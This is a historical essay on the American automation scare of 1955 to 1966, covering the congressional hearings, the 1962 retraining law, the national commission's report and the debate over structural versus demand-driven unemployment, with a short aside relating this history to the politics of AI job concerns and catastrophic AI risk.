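# The 1960s Automation Scare and the Politics of AI Risk

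## What Americans feared about automation between 1955 and 1966

During the automation scare, from about 1955 to 1966, the American public and government officials feared that automatic machinery and computers would put large numbers of people permanently out of work. Union leaders, economists, magazine writers and two presidents took the possibility seriously. Congress held hearings on it in 1955, passed a retraining law in 1962 and created a national commission in 1964. By the time the commission reported in February 1966, unemployment had fallen below 4 percent and people were worried instead about inflation and a shortage of workers.

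### The words and the machines

Standard dictionaries did not yet include the word "automation" in October 1955, when a subcommittee of Congress held the first hearings on the subject. One witness defined it as the automatic handling of parts between stages of production, as when an engine block moves from drill to drill without anyone lifting it. The Joint Committee on the Economic Report's *Automation and Technological Change* (1955), the report on those hearings, added a narrower definition based on feedback. A sensor measures what the machine is doing and passes the reading back so that the machine can correct itself, for example when a cutting tool wears down. A household thermostat works the same way. The subcommittee then used the word for almost anything new and electronic, including computers and printed circuits.

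The word "automation" itself frightened people. Benjamin Fairless, the chairman of U.S. Steel, emphasized this in a February 1955 speech, which the Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market publisher, printed that May as *More Machines Mean More Jobs* (1955). The speech describes a poll of more than a thousand factory workers. They favoured more new and improved machines by about three to one, but the same workers opposed more automation by three to two. Fairless thought the two were identical and the fear therefore irrational, though the workers may have been sensibly distinguishing a better tool from a machine that runs without them.

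The word "cybernation" came later, when Donald Michael coined it in *Cybernation* (1962), a pamphlet for a California think tank, to avoid repeating "automation and computers". He took it from "cybernetics", the mathematician Norbert Wiener's name for the study of communication and control in people and machines. In the 1960s "cybernation" meant the joining of computers with self-regulating machines, and writers who used it usually thought something unprecedented was under way.

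People feared machines that already existed. Time's *Automation* reported that Walter Reuther, head of the Congress of Industrial Organizations, had told Congress about an engine-block line where 41 workers did a job that had once taken 117. Michael described a lathe that measured each part it cut, replaced its own worn tools and ran for five to eight hours with only an occasional check. He also described a $2,500 mechanical arm that oiled clocks on a conveyor belt, eight bearings in a second. Automatic elevators had displaced 40,000 operators in New York. The Census Bureau needed 4,100 statisticians for its tabulations in 1950 but only 50 in 1960.

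Examples like these show what a machine could do in one place, but not how widely it was used. In 1963 *Life* magazine photographed a machine tool called the Milwaukee-Matic surrounded by the 18 workers it could replace, as The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* recounts. *Life* also reported that 180 of the machines were in operation nationwide. At 18 workers each, they could replace 3,240 workers, in a country that had 5.4 million unemployed two years earlier. The first industrial robot, the Unimate, started work at a General Motors plant in 1961, lifting red-hot door handles, but it sold poorly. The American Interest, a magazine looking back decades later, puts the number of computers in the United States in the mid-1960s at about 16,000. People mainly feared what automation would do over the next twenty years.

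### The unemployment behind the fear

Unemployment made the forecasts persuasive. It averaged about 3 percent of the labour force at the end of the Korean war, in 1953. After that it rose and fell with the economy, but each boom left it higher than the boom before, according to the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966). The economics blog Conversable Economist gives 5.0 percent for June 1959, a good year, and 7.1 percent for May 1961, just after a ten-month recession. Recessions could explain the temporary rises, but not why unemployment stayed higher after each recovery. Machines seemed a likely cause because they could replace workers in good years as well as bad. The U.S. Department of Labor's history of the period, *Eras of the New Frontier and the Great Society 1961-1969*, describes a widespread fear of "massive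 and permanent unemployment" among people in low-skill jobs.

Economists had two rival explanations, and most of the policy argument of the period turns on the difference between them.

Structural unemployment is joblessness caused by a mismatch between workers and jobs. More spending alone would not cure it. For example, a coal miner in West Virginia might lose his job to a cutting machine when the nearest openings are for electronics technicians two states away. A tax cut might create more jobs for technicians, but he could not fill those either.

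A demand shortfall is joblessness caused by too little total spending. For example, a washing-machine factory might lay off its night shift because households are buying fewer machines. The laid-off workers have the skills the factory needs and live nearby, so if a tax cut leads households to buy more machines, the factory rehires them.

Displacement is the loss of particular jobs by particular workers, and it can happen while overall unemployment stays low. In 1955, a prosperous year, the Joint Committee pointed to the railway town of Altoona, Pennsylvania, where the switch to diesel locomotives had helped cause persistent unemployment. Whether similar losses in thousands of towns would add up to a national jobs crisis depended on how fast other employers were hiring.

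Politicians conflated these things, and their figures could be imprecise. At a press conference reproduced in *The President's News Conference* (Kennedy, 1962), a reporter cited a Labor Department estimate that machines replaced about 1.8 million jobholders a year. President John F. Kennedy replied that the country had to find 25,000 new jobs a week for displaced workers and new entrants to the labour market together. But 1.8 million a year is already about 35,000 a week, without counting new entrants. His figure is close to the weekly rate implied by a forecast that Michael quotes, of 13.5 million extra jobs over the decade, which covered only the growth of the labour force. Kennedy added that a growing economy could absorb the 1.8 million, apart from "special structural unemployment" in industries such as steel and coal. He therefore accepted both explanations, and still called full employment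 under automation "the major domestic challenge, really, of the sixties".

### Who was alarmed and who was not

Hardly anyone in this debate wanted to stop automation. The Joint Committee's subcommittee heard well over 20 witnesses in 1955, including several union presidents, and none opposed it. Earlier that year, Reuther had warned of "mass unemployment and catastrophic depression", but only if automation went ahead without a plan. The American Interest counts him among the calmer voices of the period because he also expected machines to eliminate dirty and tedious work. Union leaders mostly wanted employers and the government to pay for the transition through retraining, severance pay and guaranteed wages.

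Writers went much further. Wiener had argued in 1950 that the automatic machine was the equivalent of slave labour, that anyone competing with it would have to accept a slave's terms, and that the resulting unemployment would make the depression of the 1930s seem "a pleasant joke". Michael's pamphlet predicted that automation would spread well beyond the factory, replacing shop assistants and bank tellers, then middle managers, whose routine analysis a computer could do and who would have nowhere obvious to move. He thought Black workers were especially exposed, since automation was advancing on the docks and in the factories and mines where they had found their steadiest work. He also expected machines outside the laboratory to do "a credible job of original thinking" within two decades. *Cybernation*, a response in the left-wing quarterly Dissent, treated the pamphlet as settled fact and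 called Kennedy naive for objecting to a 25-hour week for electrical workers when industrial workers might soon have no hours at all. *The Triple Revolution* (1964), a memorandum to the White House from a group of intellectuals called the Ad Hoc Committee, urged a guaranteed income.

Kennedy had campaigned on the issue. As a senator, he told a union convention that automation promised abundance but carried "the dark menace of industrial dislocation" (Kennedy 1960, *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy at the AFL-CIO Convention*). As president, he called the problem "as important as any we face" (Kennedy 1962, *Statement by the President on Receiving Report on Automation*). Some clergy were uneasy too. Francis Sayre, the dean of Washington Cathedral, said automation worried him more than nuclear war, for reasons that had little to do with jobs. He thought scientists who built machines to run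 society would need theologians to tell them what kind of society to aim for, and he doubted that the churches were ready.

Business leaders were generally calm. Fairless called the fears "just plain silly" and said that the number of telephone operators had grown by 79 percent between 1940 and 1950, despite the dial telephone, and that manufacturing employment had risen 73 percent between 1939 and 1953. Starting from 1939 makes his case look stronger, because the country had not yet recovered from the Depression, and he admitted that jobs in coal and farming had shrunk. Most of the industrialists who testified in 1955 expected demand for new products to keep people busy, and some foresaw a shortage of workers. The subcommittee was most disturbed to find a threatened shortage of scientists, technicians and skilled labour at a time when the Soviet Union was training engineers nearly twice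 as fast.

The management consultant John Diebold was among the unalarmed. His 1952 book *Automation* did much to give the word its modern meaning. Diebold held that to automate, a company had to redesign its whole process, and sometimes its product, around automatic operation instead of adding clever machines to an existing factory. Michael borrowed this idea to show how deep the change would go. His example was housebuilding, where an automated industry would probably design houses without bricks rather than invent a mechanical bricklayer. Diebold did not deny that automation might raise unemployment, but he rejected the idea that computers would spread quickly through every part of the economy, and he thought education and training would reduce the harm. His own definition also gives a reason to expect automation to spread slowly, because redesigning a factory and its product takes much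 longer than buying a machine.

So the two men agreed about what automation was but disagreed about its speed, which people could in principle have measured. Diebold complained that critics argued from anecdotes and that hard facts about the spread of automation were missing. His own predictions were not always right either. He expected videophones to be commonplace by 1969 and assumed that people would soon control the weather.

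### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 1955 | Reuther warns Congress of mass unemployment; Fairless dismisses such fears the next day |
| October–November 1955 | A congressional subcommittee holds nine days of hearings on automation and recommends no major new economic legislation |
| February 1961 | *Time* magazine runs "The Automation Jobless", with 5.4 million people out of work |
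| May 1961 | Unemployment reaches 7.1 percent; Kennedy asks Congress for a retraining programme |
| 1962 | Michael publishes *Cybernation*; the retraining law passes |
| 1963 | *Life* photographs the Milwaukee-Matic and the 18 workers it could replace |
| 1964 | The Triple Revolution memorandum reaches President Lyndon Johnson; on 19 August he signs the law creating the Commission |
| January 1965 | The Commission begins its monthly meetings |
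| February 1966 | The Commission reports, with unemployment at 3.8 percent |

### The bomb, the job and the question about AI

Americans in these years also feared the bomb. Howard Bowen, the Commission's chairman, put the fear of annihilation by "the bomb" and the fear for jobs in the same paragraph of his introduction to its report. Russell Ackoff, a business expert at the Case Institute, ranked automation as the nation's second most important problem, after peace. The economist Herbert Simon thought such rankings were badly wrong. He believed that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do, but he was not worried about employment. He wrote in answer to a critic that the bogeyman of automation "consumes worrying capacity that should be saved for real problems", which for him included poverty and the bomb.

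In his remark, Simon assumed that people can only worry so much, so that one fear leaves less room for another. People now make the same assumption about artificial intelligence, where a single technology causes both fears. Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control, either because people misuse the systems or because of how the systems themselves behave.

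Two more terms make it possible to test the assumption against the record. Policy attention is the time and effort that legislators, officials and the press give an issue, as seen in hearings, bills, speeches and coverage. A durable institution is a law, agency or programme that outlives the attention that created it. Its durability depends on whether it survives, keeps its purpose and keeps its funding, and it can do some of these without the others. Under Kennedy, the Labor Department set up an Office of Manpower, Automation, and Training. In 1966 an Office of Manpower Policy, Evaluation, and Research replaced it and continued the research without "Automation" in its title.

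Concern about AI's effect on jobs could affect concern about catastrophic risk from AI in three ways. It could take up policy attention that catastrophic risk would otherwise get. It could bring in voters, officials and institutions that then take up catastrophic risk as well. Or, if the job losses don't happen when predicted, the public could stop believing anyone who warns about AI.

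## How automation became a federal policy problem

Congress took up automation through the routine work of the Joint Committee on the Economic Report, a panel of senators and representatives that reviewed the president's report on the economy each winter. In 1955 its members noticed how much the country depended on rising productivity, and in March they set up a subcommittee under Wright Patman, a Texas Democrat, to study automation's long-run effects on jobs and investment. Reuther had warned the committee of mass unemployment a month earlier, but the members cited productivity as their reason. Press interest grew through the year. When Patman opened his hearings in October, the committee remarked on how many mass-circulation magazines were running articles on whether automation was a "blessing" or a "curse".

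### The hearings of 1955 and 1960

Patman's subcommittee held fifteen sessions and examined cases from metalworking, chemicals, electronics, transport, communications and office work. The witnesses included the president of General Electric, a vice president of Ford, the heads of the railway trainmen's and telephone workers' unions, and the director of the Census.

Few of the subcommittee's witnesses expected mass layoffs. *MDTA*, Kremen's 1974 Labor Department history of the retraining law, quotes Walter Buckingham of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who thought the harm would be hard to see. The displaced worker, he said, "is not fired. He is the one who is not hired." James Mitchell, President Dwight Eisenhower's labor secretary, testified that technology had historically moved unskilled and semiskilled workers into better jobs. The subcommittee was wary of relying on new industries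 to absorb displaced workers, because an industry such as electronics would tend to be highly automated from the start. It had more confidence in the jobs that develop around a product, such as television repair and garage work.

The subcommittee's main recommendation, in November, was to keep the economy prosperous so that people who lost a job in one place could find one elsewhere. It also wanted a broad programme to promote secondary and higher education, a more effective federal employment service, better statistics on productivity and occupations, and local programmes for towns with chronic unemployment. It thought companies should pay for retraining out of what they saved by automating.

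The Joint Committee on the Economic Report asked the government to be a model employer towards its own displaced staff. For everyone else it looked first to employers, with federal help for distressed towns if local efforts failed. This first congressional inquiry into automation did not ask for the kind of retraining programme that Congress created less than seven years later. Frazier (2025), in *Lessons From 1955*, presents the recommendations as a model for AI policy but overstates them by crediting the subcommittee with urging the government to invest heavily in retraining.

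The subcommittee's calm depended on the boom. It warned that a recession could make adjustment much more painful, and that it would have to reconsider if automation began to keep new entrants to the labour market from finding jobs. A recession came in 1957, and when the committee, now renamed the Joint Economic Committee, returned to automation in 1960, business and government witnesses still denied that it would do lasting harm, but some could describe remedies already under way. The meat packer Armour had created a retraining fund of up to $500,000 the year before. Mitchell described the employment service's efforts to plan for local labour needs. Union leaders were gloomier. George Meany, the president of the AFL-CIO, the main union federation, pointed out that the steel industry was producing 3 percent less than in 1959 with 12 percent fewer workers.

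### Training plans that began with the Cold War

Labor Department officials had been working on training for years, often with the Soviet Union in mind. In August 1954 the department set up an Office of Manpower Administration to plan for mobilization and civil defence. In September 1955, a month before Patman's hearings, Mitchell started a Skills of the Work Force Program to get employers and unions to train more people for both peacetime needs and mobilization. He believed that the American "margin of advantage in the Cold War is slipping" and that better skills would restore it. Earlier in 1955 the National Manpower Council, which the Ford Foundation had established in 1951, had held a conference on work skills. Participants complained that industry invested too little in training and lured specialists away from the armed forces. In 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial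 satellite, and the shortage of technicians became a national worry.

Officials also ran into practical problems that the retraining law would later have to solve. The department's apprenticeship bureau could advise employers but had no staff qualified to run courses. The average apprentice was 21, so apprenticeship did little for a displaced man of 50, and employers took on fewer apprentices when unemployment rose. Most states also cut off unemployment benefits for workers who enrolled in a course, because they considered students unavailable for work. The notes that the U.S. Department of Labor publishes with Kremen's history list a December 1955 memorandum on income for trainees.

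There was a working model too. Pennsylvania had run courses for the unemployed since 1952 and trained 28,000 people in 1958 alone.

### Help for depressed areas

The first federal law to come out of this was meant to help depressed areas. Senator Paul Douglas of Illinois, who chaired the Joint Committee in 1955, had watched his state's southern coal regions decay. That July, before the automation hearings began, he introduced a bill to lend money to firms that moved into depressed areas, build public facilities there and retrain local workers. Automation was only one cause of their decline. Customers had also switched from coal to other fuels, and textile manufacturers had moved from New England to the South.

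Congress passed versions of the bill in 1958 and 1960, and Eisenhower vetoed both. He objected to the cost and to the loss of local responsibility, and most of his advisers thought overall growth would do more for the unemployed than aid to particular places. Vice President Richard Nixon had urged him to sign the second version because he wanted the issue out of the way before his own presidential campaign. Kennedy used the vetoes against Nixon, spending almost a month in West Virginia reminding the unemployed that Republicans had twice vetoed help for them.

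Kennedy signed the Area Redevelopment Act on 1 May 1961. It included some training, but its main purpose was to attract industry. It covered only depressed areas, although millions of people elsewhere were also out of work.

### The fight over the retraining bill

A Senate committee had already recommended nationwide training in March 1960. Lyndon Johnson, then the Senate majority leader, had created the special committee under Eugene McCarthy of Minnesota after the AFL-CIO marched on Washington in 1959 to demand action on unemployment. Its members held hearings in twelve states and, by Kremen's account, heard overwhelming demand for measures against structural unemployment.

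Joseph Clark, a Pennsylvania Democrat who had served on that committee, introduced the first retraining bill in February 1961. William Cooper, an official in Pennsylvania's vocational education programme, had suggested to him in late 1959 that the federal government sponsor a national version of the state's courses. Cooper wrote the bill in the Washington headquarters of the American Vocational Association, which lobbied for vocational education. The bill relied on state vocational agencies to provide the training.

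Kennedy's labor secretary, Arthur Goldberg, was also looking for ideas. Before he took office, he asked the department for reports on training that, Kremen writes, the Eisenhower administration had not acted on. "What is Government's Role in Automation?", dated 7 November 1960, the day before the election, criticized the government for treating the retraining of experienced workers as a private matter. Another report recommended training and living allowances for the persistently unemployed. It was addressed to Goldberg on 26 January 1961, six days after Kennedy's inauguration, so Eisenhower's officials may never have had the finished version.

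On 20 April 1961 Goldberg created an Office of Automation and Manpower under Seymour Wolfbein, a deputy assistant secretary. Its staff were to study how automation affected employment, improve the testing, counselling and placement of displaced workers, and collect and share information on technological change. The administration had not yet sent Congress a retraining bill, but Goldberg wanted the office to be able to take on any duties a training law might create. Once the law was in force, the department had an Office of Manpower, Automation and Training. Goldberg also brought union leaders, employers and officials together on a presidential committee to discuss automation and industrial conflict. *Labor Market Policy American Style* (Jeung 2020) recounts that renewed fighting between unions and management soon ended the experiment.

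The Labor Department's first draft of a bill looked much like Clark's. Michael March, an analyst at the Bureau of the Budget, sent it back. He had studied the GI Bill, the education programme for veterans, and thought the vocational schools were outdated. He wanted the federal government to pay the whole cost and the Labor Department to control the training. Goldberg gave way, according to an account that comes largely from March himself, whom Kremen interviewed in 1974. On 25 May 1961, in the speech in which he proposed landing a man on the Moon, Kennedy told Congress that widespread unemployment in prosperous times would be "intolerable". On 29 May he sent Congress the bill March had wanted.

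The vocational educators objected to losing control. They predicted that the Labor Department would run a second school system, and their association submitted 34 amendments. Clark's subcommittee accepted 20 of them, with the Labor Department's approval. These changes brought the administration's bill back close to Clark's. The Senate passed the amended bill on 23 August by 60 votes to 31, with half the Republicans in favour.

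A House subcommittee on unemployment and automation kept more of the administration's version. Republicans there accepted retraining but feared that federal allowances for trainees would lead to a federal takeover of unemployment insurance, and the bill stalled in the Rules Committee. Goldberg's legislative assistant then negotiated with Charles Goodell, a New York Republican who preferred the Senate version. The House passed essentially Goodell's bill, 354 to 62, on 28 February 1962, and Kennedy signed the law on 15 March.

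Unions had done much to raise the alarm about automation, but Kremen found that their lobbyists gave retraining a low priority. They wanted the government to increase demand, and got involved only because of the struggle over who would control the training. Stanley Ruttenberg (1969), the AFL-CIO's research director at the time, who later ran the programme, remembered testifying "aggressively" for the bill. Yet Kremen's sources for the unions' lack of enthusiasm include an interview she did with Ruttenberg five years later. Both accounts could be true if the unions supported the bill once it was moving but would rather have spent their effort elsewhere.

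### What the law provided

The final text, U.S. Congress' *Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962* (1962), was a compromise that gave the schools most of what they had asked for.

| | Clark's bill | Kennedy's bill | The retraining law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could train | Unemployed heads of families over 30 with at least five years' work | Whomever the labor secretary judged eligible | Unemployed or underemployed people unlikely to find suitable full-time work without training |
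| Who could get an allowance | Trainees, through unemployment compensation | A wide group, including people with no work experience | Unemployed heads of families or households with at least three years' work, and a few young people |
| Who ran classroom training | State vocational agencies | State agencies or private schools, under agreements that the Department of Health, Education and Welfare made on the labor secretary's assignment | State vocational agencies, for trainees and occupations that the labor secretary chose |
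| Who paid | Federal and state governments | Federal government | Federal government until June 1964 for the unemployed, then half each |

Congress set no standard length for a course but required the length to be reasonable for the occupation. The labor secretary could not send people to train for a job that took less than two weeks to learn unless there were immediate openings. He also had to reasonably expect the trainee to find work in that occupation. Trainees could receive allowances for up to 52 weeks, and the amount generally could not exceed the state's average unemployment benefit. People between 19 and 22 could receive at most $20 a week, and only 5 percent of the allowance money could go to them. Congress dropped the administration's proposal to help workers pay to move to where the jobs were.

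The law also required the labor secretary to evaluate the benefits and problems of automation, find ways to detect its effects in advance, develop solutions and publish the findings. The president had to send Congress an annual report on manpower. The training programme was to expire on 30 June 1965, but the duty to study automation had no expiry date.

### Whether automation was the cause or the label

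There is good evidence that automation was a convenient label for policies people already wanted. Pennsylvania's courses, Douglas's bill and Mitchell's skills programme all began before Congress held its first automation hearing. The vocational educator who wrote the first retraining bill wanted federal money for a programme his state already had. The most bitter dispute in 1961 was over which agency would control the training, and neither side's case depended on how fast automation was spreading.

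The law's wording also supports this. The U.S. Congress began its findings with a shortage of skilled people for "the struggle for freedom", then listed automation alongside foreign competition, the relocation of industry and shifts in demand. Applicants did not have to show that a machine had taken their jobs. A coal miner who lost his job because customers had switched to oil qualified on the same terms as one replaced by a cutting machine.

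Still, nobody had drawn up this law in advance. Jeung describes the manpower laws of the 1960s as a patchwork of improvised responses, and the bargaining over the retraining bill fits that description. Officials had memoranda, a state programme to copy and a list of known obstacles, but they did not settle who would qualify, who would teach and who would pay until the fight in Congress. Kremen also relied partly on interviews with the officials involved, who had some reason to remember themselves as well prepared, although many of the documents in her notes date from the 1950s.

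The fear of automation did affect whom the law was meant to help. Ruttenberg recalled that its original purpose was to retrain workers who had lost their jobs to automation or were about to. The rules on allowances fit his account, since they favoured breadwinners with several years of work experience over school dropouts who had never had a job. He also said the original programme offered only occupational training because its designers had experienced workers in mind. Congress added basic education and literacy teaching in 1963.

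Neither account explains the timing very well. Both the alarm about automation and the training proposals existed in 1955, but they produced no federal law for six years. By early 1961 unemployment had risen sharply, and the new president had campaigned on it. The Area Redevelopment Act also passed in those conditions, and its supporters had argued mainly from the decline of particular regions. Congress would therefore probably have passed some kind of training law without the automation scare. Retraining was easy for both parties to support, because liberals saw it as help for the unemployed and conservatives saw it as a way to shorten the unemployment rolls.

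The scare probably made it easier to argue for a national programme. A machine that could replace workers anywhere was a reason to offer training across the country, rather than only in places such as declining coalfields. The duty to study automation is probably the part of the law that owes most to the scare. It took up the 1955 subcommittee's call for better statistics and continuing study. Congress authorized roughly $435 million through June 1965, but only about $8 million of that was for the part of the law that contained this duty.

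## How a national commission tested the forecast of mass unemployment

President Lyndon Johnson called for a high-level commission on automation in his January *State of the Union* (1964), as part of his plans for fighting poverty. Two weeks later, in *Remarks to the Members of the President's Advisory Committee on Labor-Management Policy* (1964), he asked a group of union and business leaders to look again at automation and displacement, which he understood to have been Kennedy's last request to them. He sent Congress a draft bill in March. His *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker* (1964) said that a technological revolution had given Americans the world's highest standard of living but had also brought lost jobs and "the spectre of poverty in the midst of plenty".

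Several senators already had their own bills. The U.S. Senate's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964), the record of a July hearing, reproduces them. Jacob Javits, a New York Republican, wanted a commission to study how technological change affected jobs and what would help displaced workers. Philip Hart, a Michigan Democrat, was more interested in how new technology, much of it developed with federal money, could meet the needs of towns and cities. Joseph Clark, who chaired the hearing, hoped the commission would also consider how disarmament might affect employment.

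The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 88-444* (1964) combined the Javits and Hart proposals, in places almost word for word. It required the Commission to assess the pace of technological change and to identify the workers, industries and places likely to lose jobs over the next ten years. The Commission also had to find community needs that technology could meet and recommend what governments should do, including how to share the costs of displacement. It could spend up to $1 million and had to report by 1 January 1966. The Senate did not confirm its members until late January 1965, so they had about a year.

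Only two of the commission's fourteen members were economists, Robert Solow of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the chairman, Howard Bowen, who was president of the University of Iowa. Daniel Bell was a sociologist, and Whitney Young led the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation. Walter Reuther, Joseph Beirne of the communications workers and Albert Hayes of the machinists came from the unions. The business members included Edwin Land of Polaroid, Philip Sporn of the American Electric Power Company and Thomas Watson of IBM. Watson joined in July 1965 after another member died, and he dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because IBM made and sold them.

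Solow also had a stake in the outcome, though his was intellectual. He had worked for the president's Council of Economic Advisers and, in 1964, had lectured in Sweden against the structural explanation of American unemployment. Charles Killingsworth, the Michigan State University labour economist who did most to defend that explanation, was not on the commission.

### The dispute over structure and demand

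McGee's *Confronting Automation* recounts that the Johnson administration turned to economists for authoritative guidance on automation, but their advice was heavily contested and sometimes contradictory. The disagreement went back to 1961, when Kennedy's Council of Economic Advisers, in *An Answer to Arthur F. Burns*, blamed the growth of unemployment on "deficiencies in total demand" rather than changes in industry and the workforce. William Martin, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, disagreed. Time's *Two Kinds of Unemployment* reports that he wanted programmes aimed at particular workers, such as retraining, and warned that a massive stimulus would cause inflation.

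The Council's explanation was "fiscal drag". When the economy recovers from a recession, incomes rise and tax receipts grow faster than government spending. The government therefore takes more purchasing power out of the economy, and the recovery stops before everyone is back at work. The Council proposed a large tax cut. In October 1963 it predicted that the cut would bring unemployment down to 4 percent, with the largest declines among teenagers, Black workers and the less skilled.

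Killingsworth thought technology and other economic changes had "twisted" the demand for labour, lowering it for workers with little schooling, as on farms, and raising it for highly educated workers, as in health care and research. He thought the labour force was adapting too slowly. His main evidence was that unemployment had risen among less-educated workers and fallen among the better educated. Looking back in *Structural unemployment without quotation marks*, Killingsworth (1979) complained that the Council had asked for a $13 billion tax cut, 100 times the roughly $130 million appropriated for the retraining law.

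Yet he had supported the tax cut, which he compared to a one-legged ladder. In 1963 he predicted that it would reduce unemployment to perhaps a little below 5 percent before employers ran short of skilled workers. The two sides therefore differed by about one percentage point on what the tax cut could achieve, but they disagreed much more about how much the government should spend on training and on creating jobs for the people it would miss.

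Solow proposed a test of the structural explanation. If mismatches were getting worse, then at two dates with similar overall demand, unemployment should be higher at the later date or more concentrated in particular groups. His lectures, reprinted in the U.S. Congress's record of joint hearings in April 1965, *1965 Manpower Report of the President* (1965), draw on a comparison by the economist Edward Denison. Measured the same way, national unemployment was 5.1 percent in both April 1950 and April 1960. State unemployment rates had moved closer together, whereas they should have spread apart if depressed regions had been falling further behind.

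Solow also described Denmark, where people had called unemployment structural until the economy began growing quickly in the late 1950s. Very few of the government's structural reforms had taken effect when the upswing started in 1957–58. Unemployment among unskilled Danish workers fell from 13.5 percent in the spring of 1957 to 2.6 percent in the autumn of 1962. The Danish case is good evidence that unemployment can look structural when demand is weak. However, the reforms may have helped in the later years, and Denmark was much smaller than the United States and had a different labour market.

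The regional comparison was a weaker answer to Killingsworth, whose argument was mainly about education. Solow admitted that the figures on unemployment by education were much less satisfactory than those on age. Killingsworth also objected to a 1961 congressional staff study that tested whether structural change had caused high unemployment since mid-1957 despite adequate demand. He pointed out that no structuralist had claimed demand was adequate in those years. The study found no support for the hypothesis it tested, and economists kept citing it as a refutation of his view.

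### The arithmetic of unemployment

The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress held that the general level of unemployment depended on whether output grew as fast as the capacity to produce it. Suppose a factory's 1,000 workers make 1,000 refrigerators a year, and each becomes 3 percent more productive. If sales stay at 1,000, the factory needs only about 971 workers. If 15 more people also want jobs there, sales have to rise to about 1,045 to employ everyone. Shorter hours would reduce the required increase, because the same amount of work would occupy more people.

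For the whole economy, unemployment falls only when output grows faster than productivity plus the labour force, less the fall in average hours.

From 1947 to 1953, output grew by 5.2 percent a year and the labour force by only about 1 percent, because few children had been born in the 1930s. From 1953 to 1960, output growth slowed to 2.4 percent a year while labour force growth rose to 1.5 percent, and unemployment rose from 2.9 to 5.6 percent. After 1960, output grew by slightly more than 4.5 percent a year, and unemployment was down to 4.1 percent by the end of 1965.

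The Commission calculated that only 0.4 percentage points more growth a year would have stopped unemployment from rising between 1953 and 1960. The failure of policy looks this small only under an assumption, stated in a footnote, that productivity would have grown no faster than it actually did in those years. At the postwar trend rate of productivity growth, the shortfall is almost four times as large.

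| Percent a year, 1953–60 | With recorded productivity growth | With trend productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | about 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Plus labour force growth | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Less fall in hours | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Output growth needed | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Actual output growth | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Shortfall | 0.4 | 1.5 |

The Commission did not give the recorded rate in its discussion. The 1.7 percent here follows from its other figures if hours fell by 0.4 percent a year, the top of its long-run range. The 0.4 shortfall also nearly restates the rise in unemployment, which was 2.7 points in seven years, or about 0.4 points a year.

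As a guide to policy, 0.4 is probably too low. A company with idle machines and underemployed staff can often fill new orders without hiring anyone, so faster output growth would also have raised productivity. Output would then have had to grow faster still. The Commission warned that the factors in its calculation were not independent. Garth Mangum, its executive secretary, similarly told the U.S. Congress in April 1965 that sustained fast growth might raise productivity.

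Even so, the larger shortfall does not support the forecast of mass unemployment. The economy would have needed to grow by 3.9 percent a year, and it grew faster than that both before 1953 and after 1960. The next decade looked harder, because the Commission expected the labour force to grow by 1.9 percent a year until about 1970 and productivity to keep growing at about 2.8 percent. Output would have to grow by more than 4 percent a year just to keep unemployment where it was, and the economy had seldom, if ever, grown faster than 3.5 percent for long.

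This arithmetic could not settle the dispute with the structuralists. It showed how much output had to grow, and Killingsworth could have accepted every number while still doubting that employers would hire the unemployed when output grew.

### How fast technology was changing

The alarming forecasts also assumed that technology was changing much faster than before. The Commission had no direct measure of technological change, so it used output per man-hour, the amount the economy produces for each hour of work.

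In the private economy, output per man-hour grew by 2 percent a year over the 35 years before the end of the Second World War, and by 3.2 percent a year from 1947 to 1965. Much of the increase came from farming, where productivity was rising by 5.7 percent a year. Without farming, the rates were 2 percent before the war and 2.5 percent after it. The earlier period also included the Depression, which makes the postwar years look better. The Commission concluded that productivity growth had sped up without a sharp break, and that a sharp break was unlikely in the next decade. It still took the increase seriously. At 3 percent a year, output per man-hour doubles in about 24 years, a little over half a working life.

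Bell had already used productivity figures to answer the alarmists in August 1965, and a reader objected in a letter to The New York Review of Books that this gave the figures "an undue aura of authority". The reader quoted Solomon Fabricant, an economist who had helped develop the figures, as saying that the problem of measurement was still unsolved. The Commission agreed that output per man-hour also depends on workers' education and equipment, but argued that any technological change large enough to transform the economy would still show up in that measure. The argument is reasonable for machines already in wide use, but productivity figures from 1965 could not reveal much about machines that few companies had bought.

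The Commission relied on studies of how long inventions take to spread. Frank Lynn examined 20 major innovations and measured the average time from a basic discovery to recognition of its commercial potential, and from that recognition to a product or process on the market.

| Period | Discovery to recognition (years) | Recognition to market (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1885–1919 | 30 | 7 | 37 |
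| 1920–44 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| 1945–64 | 9 | 5 | 14 |

Industrial innovations, including the factory machinery that people feared most, took an average of 34 years to arrive, compared with 20 years for consumer innovations.

Edwin Mansfield studied 12 innovations in four industries, including the diesel locomotive and the continuous mining machine. An average of about 14 years passed between invention and first use. It then took one to 15 years for half the firms in the industry to adopt the innovation. Unlike Lynn, Mansfield found only a slight and unclear tendency for innovations to spread faster than in the past.

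The Commission inferred from these studies that a major discovery might take 14 years to reach its first commercial use, and perhaps another five to have a large effect on the economy. Almost anything that would matter by 1976 should therefore already be visible in 1966. The Commission acknowledged that the samples were small, but the two researchers found similar delays.

The lags are more reassuring about unknown inventions than about the computer, which companies had already been using for a decade. An article in The New York Review of Books offered other evidence about the computer. It quoted the journalist Charles Silberman, who had found in January 1965 that no major American industry had a fully automated process. The Labor Department had also studied 36 large industries and saw no likelihood of "computerization" in 16 of them over the coming decade.

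The Commission asked the Bureau of Labor Statistics to project employment in 1975, taking known technologies into account. The Bureau projected 88.7 million jobs, 18.3 million more than in 1964, but it had assumed 3 percent unemployment, so the total was not evidence against mass unemployment. The projection was more informative about the kinds of work people would do. The Bureau expected unskilled jobs to remain, with about as many labourers outside farms and mines as in 1964, and it expected the number of semiskilled operatives to grow by nearly 2 million.

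The commission did find a serious problem for Black workers and other minorities. If they kept the same share of each occupation as in 1964, their unemployment rate in 1975 would be more than five times the rate for the whole labour force. Even if they continued moving into better jobs at the recent pace, it would be about two and a half times as high.

### The verdict and the dissents

The Commission concluded that the high unemployment after 1953 was "the consequence of passive public policy". Demand had grown too slowly, and technology, which the Commission said "eliminates jobs, not work", had mostly determined which people lost their jobs.

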